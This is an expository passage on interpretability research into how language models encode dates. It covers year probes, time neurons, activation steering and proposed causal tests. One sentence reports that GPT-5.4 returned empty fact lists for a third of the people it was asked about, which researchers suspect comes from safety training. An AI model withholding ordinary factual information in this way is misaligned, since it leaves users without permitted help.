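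They counted countries rather than individual places because many place names are ambiguous. Fully, for example, is a town in Switzerland, and a search for its name would mostly find the English adverb. The result therefore shows that coverage of a country helps with places in it, but gives little evidence about obscure places in well-covered countries. A place's population, another possible measure of prominence, did not correlate with the error.

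Larger models made smaller location errors on every continent, but the errors became more unequal, both between countries and between continents. Inequality depends on ratios, so it can rise even as every error falls. If one country's error falls from 400 to 100 km and another's from 1,000 to 500 km, the second goes from two and a half times the first to five times. Dates may behave the same way, though two models are too few to establish a trend. The typical dating error is about 10% larger for people without an entity vector than for people with one in Llama-2-7B, but no larger in Pythia, the weaker model.

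Places in New York City are a more extreme example of obscurity. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe on Llama-2-70B had an R² of 0.36 for them, against 0.91 for places worldwide. Gurnee and Tegmark had expected a poor result because most of the schools, churches and housing projects in the set are little known. But the comparison has the same weakness as the one for dates, because within a single city an error of a few kilometres is enough to make R² low.

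### How studies select well-known names

Many studies of year directions use samples that leave out most obscure names. Gurnee and Tegmark left them out by limiting the number of deaths per decade and requiring at least 5,000 page views over three years. They used page views as a proxy for whether a language model should be expected to know of an item. The threshold is low, at fewer than five views a day, but it still removes the long tail of rarely viewed items. Heinzerling and Inui kept only entities in the top tenth by the average of their ranks for Wikidata links and Wikipedia article length. Their probes also predict the year in the model's answer rather than the true year, so the model's wrong answers don't lower the score.

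The limit of 350 deaths per decade also makes it hard to separate the effects of fame and period, because it excluded hardly anyone from antiquity. A minor Roman official can be in the dataset while a better-known official from 1750 is not. Some of the large errors for the ancient world may therefore be due to obscurity, and some to the crowding of distant years in activation space.

In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B for the birth and death years of people in Wikidata. With the best prompts, the model gave the right year for 72% of births and 67% of deaths. The researchers then removed the people whose years it got wrong and fitted partial least squares probes on the rest. The probes reached an R² above 0.8.

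This makes sense because they wanted to find out how a model compares two dates it can recall, but the R² doesn't apply to the roughly one person in three whom they removed. In the example with Thomas Harwood, R² is 0.93 for the people whose dates the model recalls, 0.48 for the rest and 0.78 overall, so a filter of this kind can make a probe look much better. El-Shangiti and colleagues list the lack of a thorough error analysis among their limitations.

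### Evidence from question answering

When researchers ask models for dates, accuracy differs greatly with the name's popularity. This is only indirect evidence about year probes, because an answer normally counts as correct only if the year is exact, whereas a probe gets partial credit for a year that is close.

An exact year also requires more information than a rough date. Li (2026) points out in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* that choosing one year between 1500 and 2025 takes about 9 bits. By the same calculation, choosing the century takes about 2.4 bits (log₂ 5.25). A model may therefore hold enough information for a probe to predict the date fairly well and still get the year wrong when asked.

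Li asked 201 models 1,400 factual questions, many of them about the year in which a university, museum, bridge or town was founded. As a measure of prominence, Li counted the language editions of Wikipedia that have an article on the subject, and compared the average share of correct answers for names and years:

| Language editions | Questions | Names | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 126 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
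| 6 to 15 | 127 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 16 or more | 39 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

Models answer questions about years much better for moderately prominent subjects than for obscure ones, but further prominence doesn't seem to help. The last row covers only 39 questions, so the small drop may be chance. Li's explanation for the plateau is that models need to see each fact mentioned, not just its subject. Thousands of texts name a famous bridge, but few give the year it opened. Correct answers correlated at 0.77 with English Wikipedia page views on a subset of 78 questions, and at 0.50 with the number of language editions on the full set.

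Accuracy also depends on the kind of subject. Among equally prominent subjects, models did better than expected on the founding years of journals and much worse on those of towns. Li suggests this is because bibliographies are full of journal names and dates, while a town's founding year often appears in only one section of its article. Death years may also be relatively easy, since reference works tend to print them right after a person's name.

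*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) bears more directly on probes because it studied linear representations. It found that how well a linear map captured a factual relation, such as the one between France and Paris, depended strongly on how often the relation's subjects and objects occurred together in the training text. If this also holds for dates, the number of texts that mention a person together with the right years should predict probe errors better than the person's general fame.

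Common names cause a different problem. In Li's questions about computer scientists, after controlling for citations, models recognised 23% of those with common East Asian surnames in a form that many people share, compared with 45% of those with distinctive names. A probe for death years would have the same problem because it has to give everyone with the same name the same date.

Models gave a wrong year in 37 to 47% of cases, but a wrong capital city in fewer than 1%. Li attributes the difference to almost any four-digit number looking like a plausible year. A wrong year can still have the right decade or century. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, drew 20 answers per question from each of four models and looked for the most precise date on which at least 16 agreed. The answers might disagree on the day but share the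 year. They then trained the models to give only the shared part, or to say they didn't know if there was none. Accuracy on birth and death dates rose by 9 to 42 percentage points. This fits the idea of partial recall, but the test didn't cover obscure names, because all the people came from a Wikipedia list of especially important biographies.

A model may also fail to output facts it has stored. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, asked models to list all the facts they could about a subject. GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, but for at most 16 of 100 subjects in any other category. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training, rather than missing knowledge, is the reason. By contrast, Llama 4 Scout listed made-up facts about 91 of 100 things that don't exist. A year probe similarly returns a date for any name, real or invented, and doesn't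 show how much stored knowledge the date is based on.

The best design for a direct test comes from a study of birthdays in *Embers of Autoregression* (2023). It used four lists of 100 people, grouped by how often their names occur in about 3.6 billion words of web text. The most common names occurred at least 2,000 times and the rarest 5 to 19 times. All the names were unambiguous on Wikipedia, and the birth dates matched across the lists. For example, the eighteenth person on every list was born on September 27, 1972. If death years were matched in the same way, a fall in R² from one list to the next could not be due to a narrower range of dates, which caused most of the fall in Barenholtz's comparison.

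## Does changing the year direction change what the model says?

An accurate year probe doesn't show that the model uses the date the probe finds. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus raised this objection in his newsletter in 2023, soon after the first version of Gurnee and Tegmark's paper appeared. He had little doubt about their results, but argued that correlations with space and time aren't "causal, semantic models". He also pointed out that older methods had already recovered rough geography from text.

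The map that Gurnee and Tegmark drew from Llama-2-70B's activations puts a fair number of North American cities in the Atlantic. Ernie Davis, quoted by Marcus, suggested asking the model for the distance from one of these cities to a correctly placed one. He expected that the wrong position wouldn't affect the answer, which would be evidence that the model doesn't use the map. One could run the same test on dates by picking a person whom the probe places a century too late and asking the model whether that person died before somebody else.

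A correct answer would be hard to interpret. The model might ignore the year direction, or the fitted weights might produce the wrong date from an activation that contains the right one. Researchers avoid this ambiguity by changing the activation and checking whether the model's answer changes accordingly.

Gurnee and Tegmark first wrote in their abstract that models learn "not merely superficial statistics, but literal world models", but in the final version they claimed only basic ingredients of a world model. They were more careful in the body of the early version. There they noted that a date can be readable from a model's activations without the model using it, and they only conjectured that a causal world model lies behind the model's predictions. Their evidence that the model uses dates came from single neurons.

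### Time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark found neurons whose input or output weights closely match a year probe. A neuron with matching input weights computes roughly the same weighted sum as the probe. These neurons are better evidence that the model uses the year direction than a probe's score is, because the model learned their weights in its own training and applies them every time it runs. But they don't show what the rest of the model does with the result.

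Researchers tested this on the layer 19 neuron in Llama-2-7B whose activation tracks release dates. Each prompt named a work and its creator and ended in "was written in 19", so that the next token should be the decade digit. They fixed the neuron at one value for all tokens of the prompt, repeated this for a range of values, and tracked the five most probable next tokens. Changing this one neuron could change the predicted token for all three works tested, a famous song, a film and a book.

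For comparison, they did the same with nine other neurons from layer 19. With so small a control, the time neuron would have the largest effect of the ten one time in ten even if it were no different from the others. The nine are just the first in the layer's numbering, so their outputs may be smaller than the time neuron's, and they may not affect digits at all. A better control would use neurons that also change the probability of digits but don't follow the date. Because the time neuron was fixed on every token, including the "19", the change may also act directly on the choice of digit and not on the date of the work.

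In a second experiment, they tested two time neurons and two "space neurons", which respond to location. They set each neuron to zero separately while Llama-2-7B processed Wikipedia articles, and listed the ten positions in the text where this most increased the loss (the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token).

| Neuron | Type | Largest increase in loss | Tokens in the top ten that are digits of a year |
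|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 18, no. 9387 | time | 2.25 | 0 |
| Layer 19, no. 3610 | time | 1.08 | 2 |
| Layer 20, no. 7573 | space | 2.11 | 0 |
| Layer 20, no. 7423 | space | 1.97 | 2 |

If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, an increase of 2.25 means the probability of the correct token fell to about a tenth of its original value, and an increase of 1.08 means it fell to about a third. Only two of the twenty tokens for the time neurons belong to years, the same number as for the space neurons. Most of the other tokens for the time neurons begin the title of a song or album.

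This doesn't necessarily count against the time neurons. For the layer 18 neuron, seven of the ten passages mention a year from 1991 to 1993 shortly before the missing word, as in "was released in November 1992 as the second single from her album". A model can use the date to rule out most of a singer's albums, so removing information about time should make the title harder to predict. However, a neuron that responded to pop music of the early 1990s would produce the same list. The ten worst cases also reveal little about the average effect, which would show whether the neuron matters more for dates than for other things.

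### Moving Karl Popper's birth year

Heinzerling and Inui changed the activations along a direction instead of changing a neuron. They asked Llama-2-13B "In what year was Karl Popper born?" and edited the activations around the end of the name:

h ← h + αu

Here u is one of the directions that partial least squares found for birth years, and α is the strength of the edit. They tried 80 values of α, covering the spread of the training names along u. A change in only one place often has little effect because later layers can compensate for it. They therefore edited five neighbouring layers, centred on about layer 12 of 40, and up to four tokens in each.

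The table gives the model's answers for three of the six directions that they list for Popper. Strengths are relative to the largest edit.

| Edit strength | Direction 1 | Direction 2 | Direction 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | 1941 | 1955 | 2012 |
| +0.5 | 1932 | 1940 | 1964 |
| +0.3 | 1929 | 1930 | 1929 |
| +0.1 | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| 0 (no edit) | 1902 | 1902 | 1902 |
| −0.1 | 1887 | 1902 | 1882 |
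| −0.4 | 1619 | 1902 | 1882 |
| −0.8 | 1888 | 1902 | 1880 |
| −1.0 | 1815 | 1902 | 1880 |
| Rank correlation | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.98 |

The first direction is most closely related to birth years in the activations, but the fifth changes the model's answer more consistently. The best direction for reading a date is therefore not always the best for changing the model's answer. *Pretty Linear Liars* found the same for ridge probes.

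Heinzerling and Inui tested the edit on 100 people they hadn't used to fit the directions. The rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the year in the answer averaged 0.84. It was 0.90 for the year someone's career started, but only 0.65 for the population of a place and 0.55 for longitude. This is much stronger evidence than the neuron experiments provide, because the answers change in the predicted order and for many people.

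A rank correlation of 0.84 allows coarse control. If the model answered 1902 for the weaker half of the edit strengths and 1950 for the stronger half, the rank correlation would be √(1 − 1/2²), or about 0.87. Direction 2 has the same score, although it can't make Popper's birth year any earlier. The average of 0.84 shows that edits usually move the answer the right way, but not that an edit of a given strength moves it by a predictable number of years.

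### Jumps and plateaus

The answers stay the same over a range of edit strengths and then jump. Some years also recur, with 1929 appearing under three of the six directions and 1882, 1887 and 1955 under two each. Heinzerling and Inui suggest that tokens and frequent numbers are partly responsible. Llama-2 writes years digit by digit, so a small push can change the third digit from 0 to 2, and the model then outputs the most probable last digit. The effect is more extreme for populations. For Zittau, a small German town, edits raised the model's answer from 40,000 to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion, which are familiar figures for the populations of China and the world.

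The curved arrangement of years could also contribute. In the illustrative arch of years from the earlier derivation, 1700 is at (−0.73, −0.54) and 2020 is at (0.73, −0.54). A straight line between them passes far below 1860, which is at the top of the arch. The midpoint of that line is 0.73 from 1700 and 2020, 0.86 from 1780 and 1940, and 1.14 from 1860. If the model answered with the nearest of these five years, moving along the line would change its answer directly from 1700 to 2020.

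Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, observed such jumps in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the model questions about weekdays, months, letters and people's ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?". They then moved its activations from one answer to another in 50 steps, either in a straight line or along a curve fitted through the average activations for each answer. On the curve, the probability passed smoothly from each answer to its neighbour. On the straight line, it jumped between answers that aren't neighbours, and sometimes went to unrelated words near the middle. They didn't test calendar years, but ages also form an open, ordered curve.

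The order in which the answers appear also helps distinguish a timeline from a lookup. Suppose the model had a separate feature for each decade, at right angles to one another, and that Popper's activation had a value of 1 for the 1900s and 0 for the rest. A year direction fitted to such a model gives each decade a weight proportional to its date. Relative to the 1900s feature, moving along this direction raises the 2010s feature eleven times as fast as the 1910s feature. By the time the 2010s feature equals the 1900s feature, the 1920s feature has gained less than a fifth as much. The answer should therefore jump straight from the 1900s to the 2010s.

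Along direction 5, the model instead answers 1902, 1929, 1957, 1964, 1968 and 2012 in turn. This is evidence against fully separate decades, but not against overlapping periods. The example also covers only one person and the best of six directions. The averages over 100 people can't distinguish gradual change from sudden jumps, because many jumps at different strengths also average to a smooth curve. Distinguishing them would require counting how often each person's answers pass through the decades in between.

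### Death years move too

Edits along a birth-year direction also change other answers. When Heinzerling and Inui made these edits and asked for a person's death year, the model's answers had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the strength of the edit. They ran the same test for many pairs of properties, including populations, elevations and coordinates. In Llama-2-13B, the average correlation was 0.85 for the property they meant to change and 0.58 for the others. In Llama-2-7B, the averages were 0.65 and 0.53.

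Death years could move for at least three reasons:

- The model has a shared time coordinate, from which it reads both birth and death.
- The edit moves the name along a general scale from small to large, as Heinzerling and Inui suggested for Llama-2-7B.
- The model estimates when someone died partly from when they were born, as a person would.

The average side effect suggests that a general scale shared across properties is at least part of the explanation. If birth and death years shared only a representation of time, birth-year edits should hardly affect properties such as elevation, and the average over all pairs should be low. The correlation for death years is only 0.10 above that average, and the side effects have a standard deviation of 0.18. The link between birth and death years is therefore not unusually strong, and whatever causes the other side effects could account for most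 of it.

Heinzerling and Inui suggest that Llama-2-13B combines this scale with directions for particular properties. They also warn that real relations between properties complicate the comparison. For instance, higher places tend to have fewer inhabitants, and a model that used such relations would produce some side effects even if it stored every property separately.

The size of the shift would help to distinguish the explanations, but a rank correlation doesn't measure it. Popper was born in 1902 and died in 1994. If an edit makes the model answer that he was born in 1882, a model that keeps his life span plausible should move his death to about 1974. If the edit acts on a general scale, the two shifts need not be equal, so some edits should produce impossible lives, such as a life span of 200 years or a death before birth. If the model stores the two dates entirely separately and doesn't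 use one to estimate the other, it should still answer that he died in 1994, though the measured side effect already counts against this explanation.

### Comparing two people

A model might use the year direction only to write out a year. Davis's test demands more, because the model has to use a position to answer a different question. El-Shangiti and colleagues came close to this for dates when they asked questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?". They left the first name alone and edited the last token of the second:

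h ← h + α · v/‖v‖

Here v is the first partial least squares direction for the property, and dividing v by its length makes α the size of the edit. The experiment measured the share of answers that changed. In an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, edits for birth and death years changed clearly more answers than edits along random directions. The gap was much smaller for latitude. Tests with birth years in Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B gave similar results.

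The edits worked only in about the first half of the layers. In Mistral, the effect peaked near layer 11 and disappeared around layer 16 of 32. In Qwen2.5, it peaked near layers 3 and 12 and disappeared around layer 16 of 28. This agrees with the account of recall by Geva and colleagues, in which attention carries the facts from the name to the end of the question. After that, changing the name's activation no longer affects the answer.

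The models weren't very good at the comparisons to begin with. For Llama 3 8B, the questions used only people whose years the model had given correctly, yet accuracy depended heavily on the wording:

| Comparison in Llama 3 8B | Worst of ten prompts | Best of ten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Birth years | 50.0% | 75.6% |
| Death years | 50.1% | 74.8% |
| Latitudes | 37.8% | 56.0% |

Random guessing would be right 50% of the time, so if the model sometimes compared the dates correctly and otherwise guessed, an accuracy of 75.6% would mean that it compared them in about half the cases. The best prompts for birth years reached 67% in Mistral and 58% in Qwen2.5. Some prompts scored below 10% in Qwen2.5, probably because it didn't reply in the required form. El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that models first extract each person's year from a linear subspace and then use it to answer, but with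 these accuracies, that can be only part of how the models answer.

A changed answer is also weak evidence on its own, because the measure counts every change, whether or not it is the expected one. Moving Y to a later birth year should only change the answer to "Was X born before Y?" from "no" to "yes". An edit that merely disrupted the model would also change some answers from "yes" to "no".

Random directions are also an easy control to beat. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and a random direction mostly points where real activations hardly vary. The first partial least squares direction tends to follow dimensions where activations vary a lot, so pushing along it might disturb the model more even if the date played no part. A fairer control would be a direction unrelated to dates along which activations vary just as much. El-Shangiti and colleagues note that the result depends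 heavily on α and that they didn't explore this fully.

The same experiment could provide much stronger evidence if the researchers recorded how large an edit it takes to change each answer. Lionel Messi was born two years after Cristiano Ronaldo, so moving Messi slightly earlier should change the answer to "Was Messi born before Ronaldo?" Changing the answer to "Was Einstein born before Newton?" would require moving Newton more than two centuries later. If the necessary edit grew steadily with the gap between the two birth years, that would strongly suggest that the model compares positions along the direction.

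### Edits that work for the wrong reason

Editing an activation along a direction can change the model's answer even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this happens when a researcher replaces an activation's position along one direction with the position of an activation from another prompt.

Changing an activation along a year direction can change the model's answer even if the model never used that direction to represent dates. Suppose an activation has two values. The first follows the date, but no later layer reads it. The second strongly affects the answer, but is always 0 in practice. An early person has the activation (−1, 0) and a late person has (1, 0). Along the direction halfway between the two axes, (1, 1)/√2, the early person's position is −0.71 and the late person's is 0.71. Giving the early person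 the late person's position means adding 1.41 times the direction, which is (1, 1), so the activation becomes (0, 1). The answer changes because the second value is now 1 instead of 0.

This is less of a danger with partial least squares than with methods that search for the direction that changes the answer most. A value that never varies has no covariance with the year, so the first direction leaves it out. But a very large edit can push activations far outside their normal range, where later layers may respond in ways they otherwise wouldn't.

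### Edits to written years

Several studies from 2026 tested written years instead of names. In *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?*, van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues (2026) studied how a written year affects verb tense in OLMo2-7B, an open research model. After "In 1960 there", the model predicts "was", while after a future year it predicts a word like "will". They searched for a single direction along which replacing one year's position with another's would make the tense follow the new year, and found one at the year's last token in layers 4 to 22.

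The controls here are stronger than those for names. The search found no such direction in a model with random weights. Random directions in the trained model didn't work, and neither did swaps with phrases that contain no year, such as "In summary there". Swaps with four-digit numbers that don't refer to time did work, with over 90% accuracy in early layers. The direction therefore seems to encode which year a number looks like before the model distinguishes years from other numbers.

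This shows that a single direction can control how a model uses a date, but the test requires very little ordering of the years. To get the tense right, the direction only has to separate years before about 2024 from later ones, so 1460 and 1960 could have the same position along it.

van Adrichem and colleagues also found that models don't keep one consistent idea of the present. A system prompt that gave a different current year changed the model's answer to direct questions about the year in 94.6% of 351 cases, but it changed the year at which the verbs switch tense in only 1.7%. A model could still place all past years on one timeline. But the result counts against the simplest version of the timeline reading, in which everything the model does with time depends on the same coordinate.

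*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) gives another reason to distinguish a date's presence in the activations from its use. It tested three models with 160 million to 1 billion parameters on prompts that give the year an event began and that the model should continue with a later year. The experiment replaced the early-layer activations at the last two digits of the year with those from an otherwise identical prompt with a different year. In the fully trained models, this lowered the score by 0.67 to 0.74, so the answers depended heavily on these activations. Early in training, the same replacement raised the score by 0.08 to 0.32, so the year was already affecting the answers but making them worse. Since the experiment replaced whole activations, it doesn't show which direction was responsible.

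### Steering release dates and historical periods

Modell returned to names and tried to change release dates in Llama-2-7B. The edits follow a curve fitted to the activations instead of a straight year direction:

x ← x + α·φ(z)

Here z is the target year and φ(z) is the point for that year on a three-dimensional curve. Modell took 1,400 songs, films and books, 200 from each decade, and edited the activation at the last token of each title, one layer at a time, with targets from 1950 to 2020. Modell measured success by the probability that the model completed a sentence about the release date with a year within two years of the target.

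The edits had some success. They worked best at layer 8 or 14, depending on the work's decade. The effect dropped sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20, much as in the comparison experiments. Their success also depended on the target year. Except for targets in the 1950s, the edits hardly changed the probability that the model would complete the sentence with a year, so they didn't simply disrupt its output.

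All the reported edits use α = 100. In Modell's definitions, φ(z) is the part of an activation that represents the year z, so α = 1 already adds the normal amount for a work from the target year. An edit has to be larger than this to outweigh the work's own date, but α = 100 takes the activation far outside its usual range, so the success of these edits is weaker evidence that the model normally uses this curve to determine release dates. Comparing them with equally large edits along a straight line would show whether following the curve helps.

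An and colleagues steered whole texts towards a historical period by adding a vector for the era. With a vector for early modern English, Qwen2.5-14B answered a question about how to live well with "Thou shalt know thyselfe first". They then removed the part of the vector related to writing style and measured the share of people and things in the answers that came from after the target era. The share fell slightly in Qwen2.5-14B, from 0.19 to 0.17, but with one of their methods it rose in Gemma 2 9B, from 0.21 to 0.31. An era vector can therefore affect which facts a model mentions as well as its style, but the two aren't cleanly separate in every model. The experiment changes the period the model writes in, which is different from the date it assigns to a song or a person.

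### Is there a year offset that all names share?

A recent experiment in *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* tests the timeline interpretation more directly, using questions such as who was president in a given year. Replacing the activation at the subject's last token with the one from a prompt that mentions another year moves the model towards that year's answer.

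If the year simply added a common time vector to every subject, one could predict the new activation from other subjects:

h(subject, year 2) ≈ h(subject, year 1) + τ(year 1, year 2)

The estimated common vector, τ, was the average difference between the activations for the two years across all other subjects with the same pair of years. Adding τ to the subject's activation reproduced only a small part of the effect of using the true activation for the second year. Most of that effect came from a change specific to the subject.

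This favours a lookup, in which the subject and the year together select a stored fact. But it isn't a clean test of the year direction, because the answers were things like names. A vector shared across subjects can't contain the name of a particular president, so it could work only if later layers still had to combine the year with the subject. If the model had already combined them by the layer in question, the change would be specific to the subject even if the model had also placed the year on a shared timeline. Questions whose answers are dates would make a fairer test.

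### An edit that would separate the two readings

Researchers could test for a shared timeline by fitting a direction on one kind of item and using it to edit another. They would fit a year direction on people, add it to the activations for song titles, and ask when each song came out. They would also ask how long each song lasts, since its length is a number that has nothing to do with its date. The possible explanations predict different answers:

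| What the model contains | Release date after a push towards later years | Length of the song |
|---|---|---|
| One time coordinate for people and songs | later | unchanged |
| A general scale from small to large | later | longer |
| Separate dates for people and songs, with no common direction | unchanged | unchanged |

None of the intervention studies described here ran this test. A probe for death years is too imprecise to put songs in order, but a researcher making an edit can choose a push large enough to have a measurable effect. The clearest evidence for a timeline would be a push that moves people's dates by 30 years, moves songs' dates by about the same amount, and leaves the lengths unchanged, while random pushes of equal size do nothing.

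If release dates moved in this way, it would show that later layers use a common time coordinate, though the dates in it could still come from a separate lookup for each item. If the release dates didn't move, the edits might be too weak or in the wrong layers. The result would support the lookup explanation only if edits along a direction fitted on songs did move the release dates.
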